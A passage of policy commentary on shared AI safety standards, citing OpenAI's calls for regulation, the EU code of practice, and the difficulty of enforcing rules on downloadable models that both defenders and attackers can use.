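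Common standards would address competitive pressure most directly, because a company could tighten its safeguards without losing customers to a rival with looser ones. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for harmonised rules and stronger public testing, and OpenAI has asked for mandatory national regulation and shared safety levels at which development should slow or stop. Axios noted a common suspicion that AI leaders exaggerate the danger to get rules that favour them. That suspicion is a reason for someone other than the largest companies to write the standards.

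The EU's code of practice already gives its signatories common procedures, but each company defines its own acceptable risk, and there is no shared limit on lost usefulness. Enforcement would also be difficult for models that anyone can download and run. A security team that needed help during an attack could still switch to one of these models, as Hugging Face did, and the attacker could use one too.
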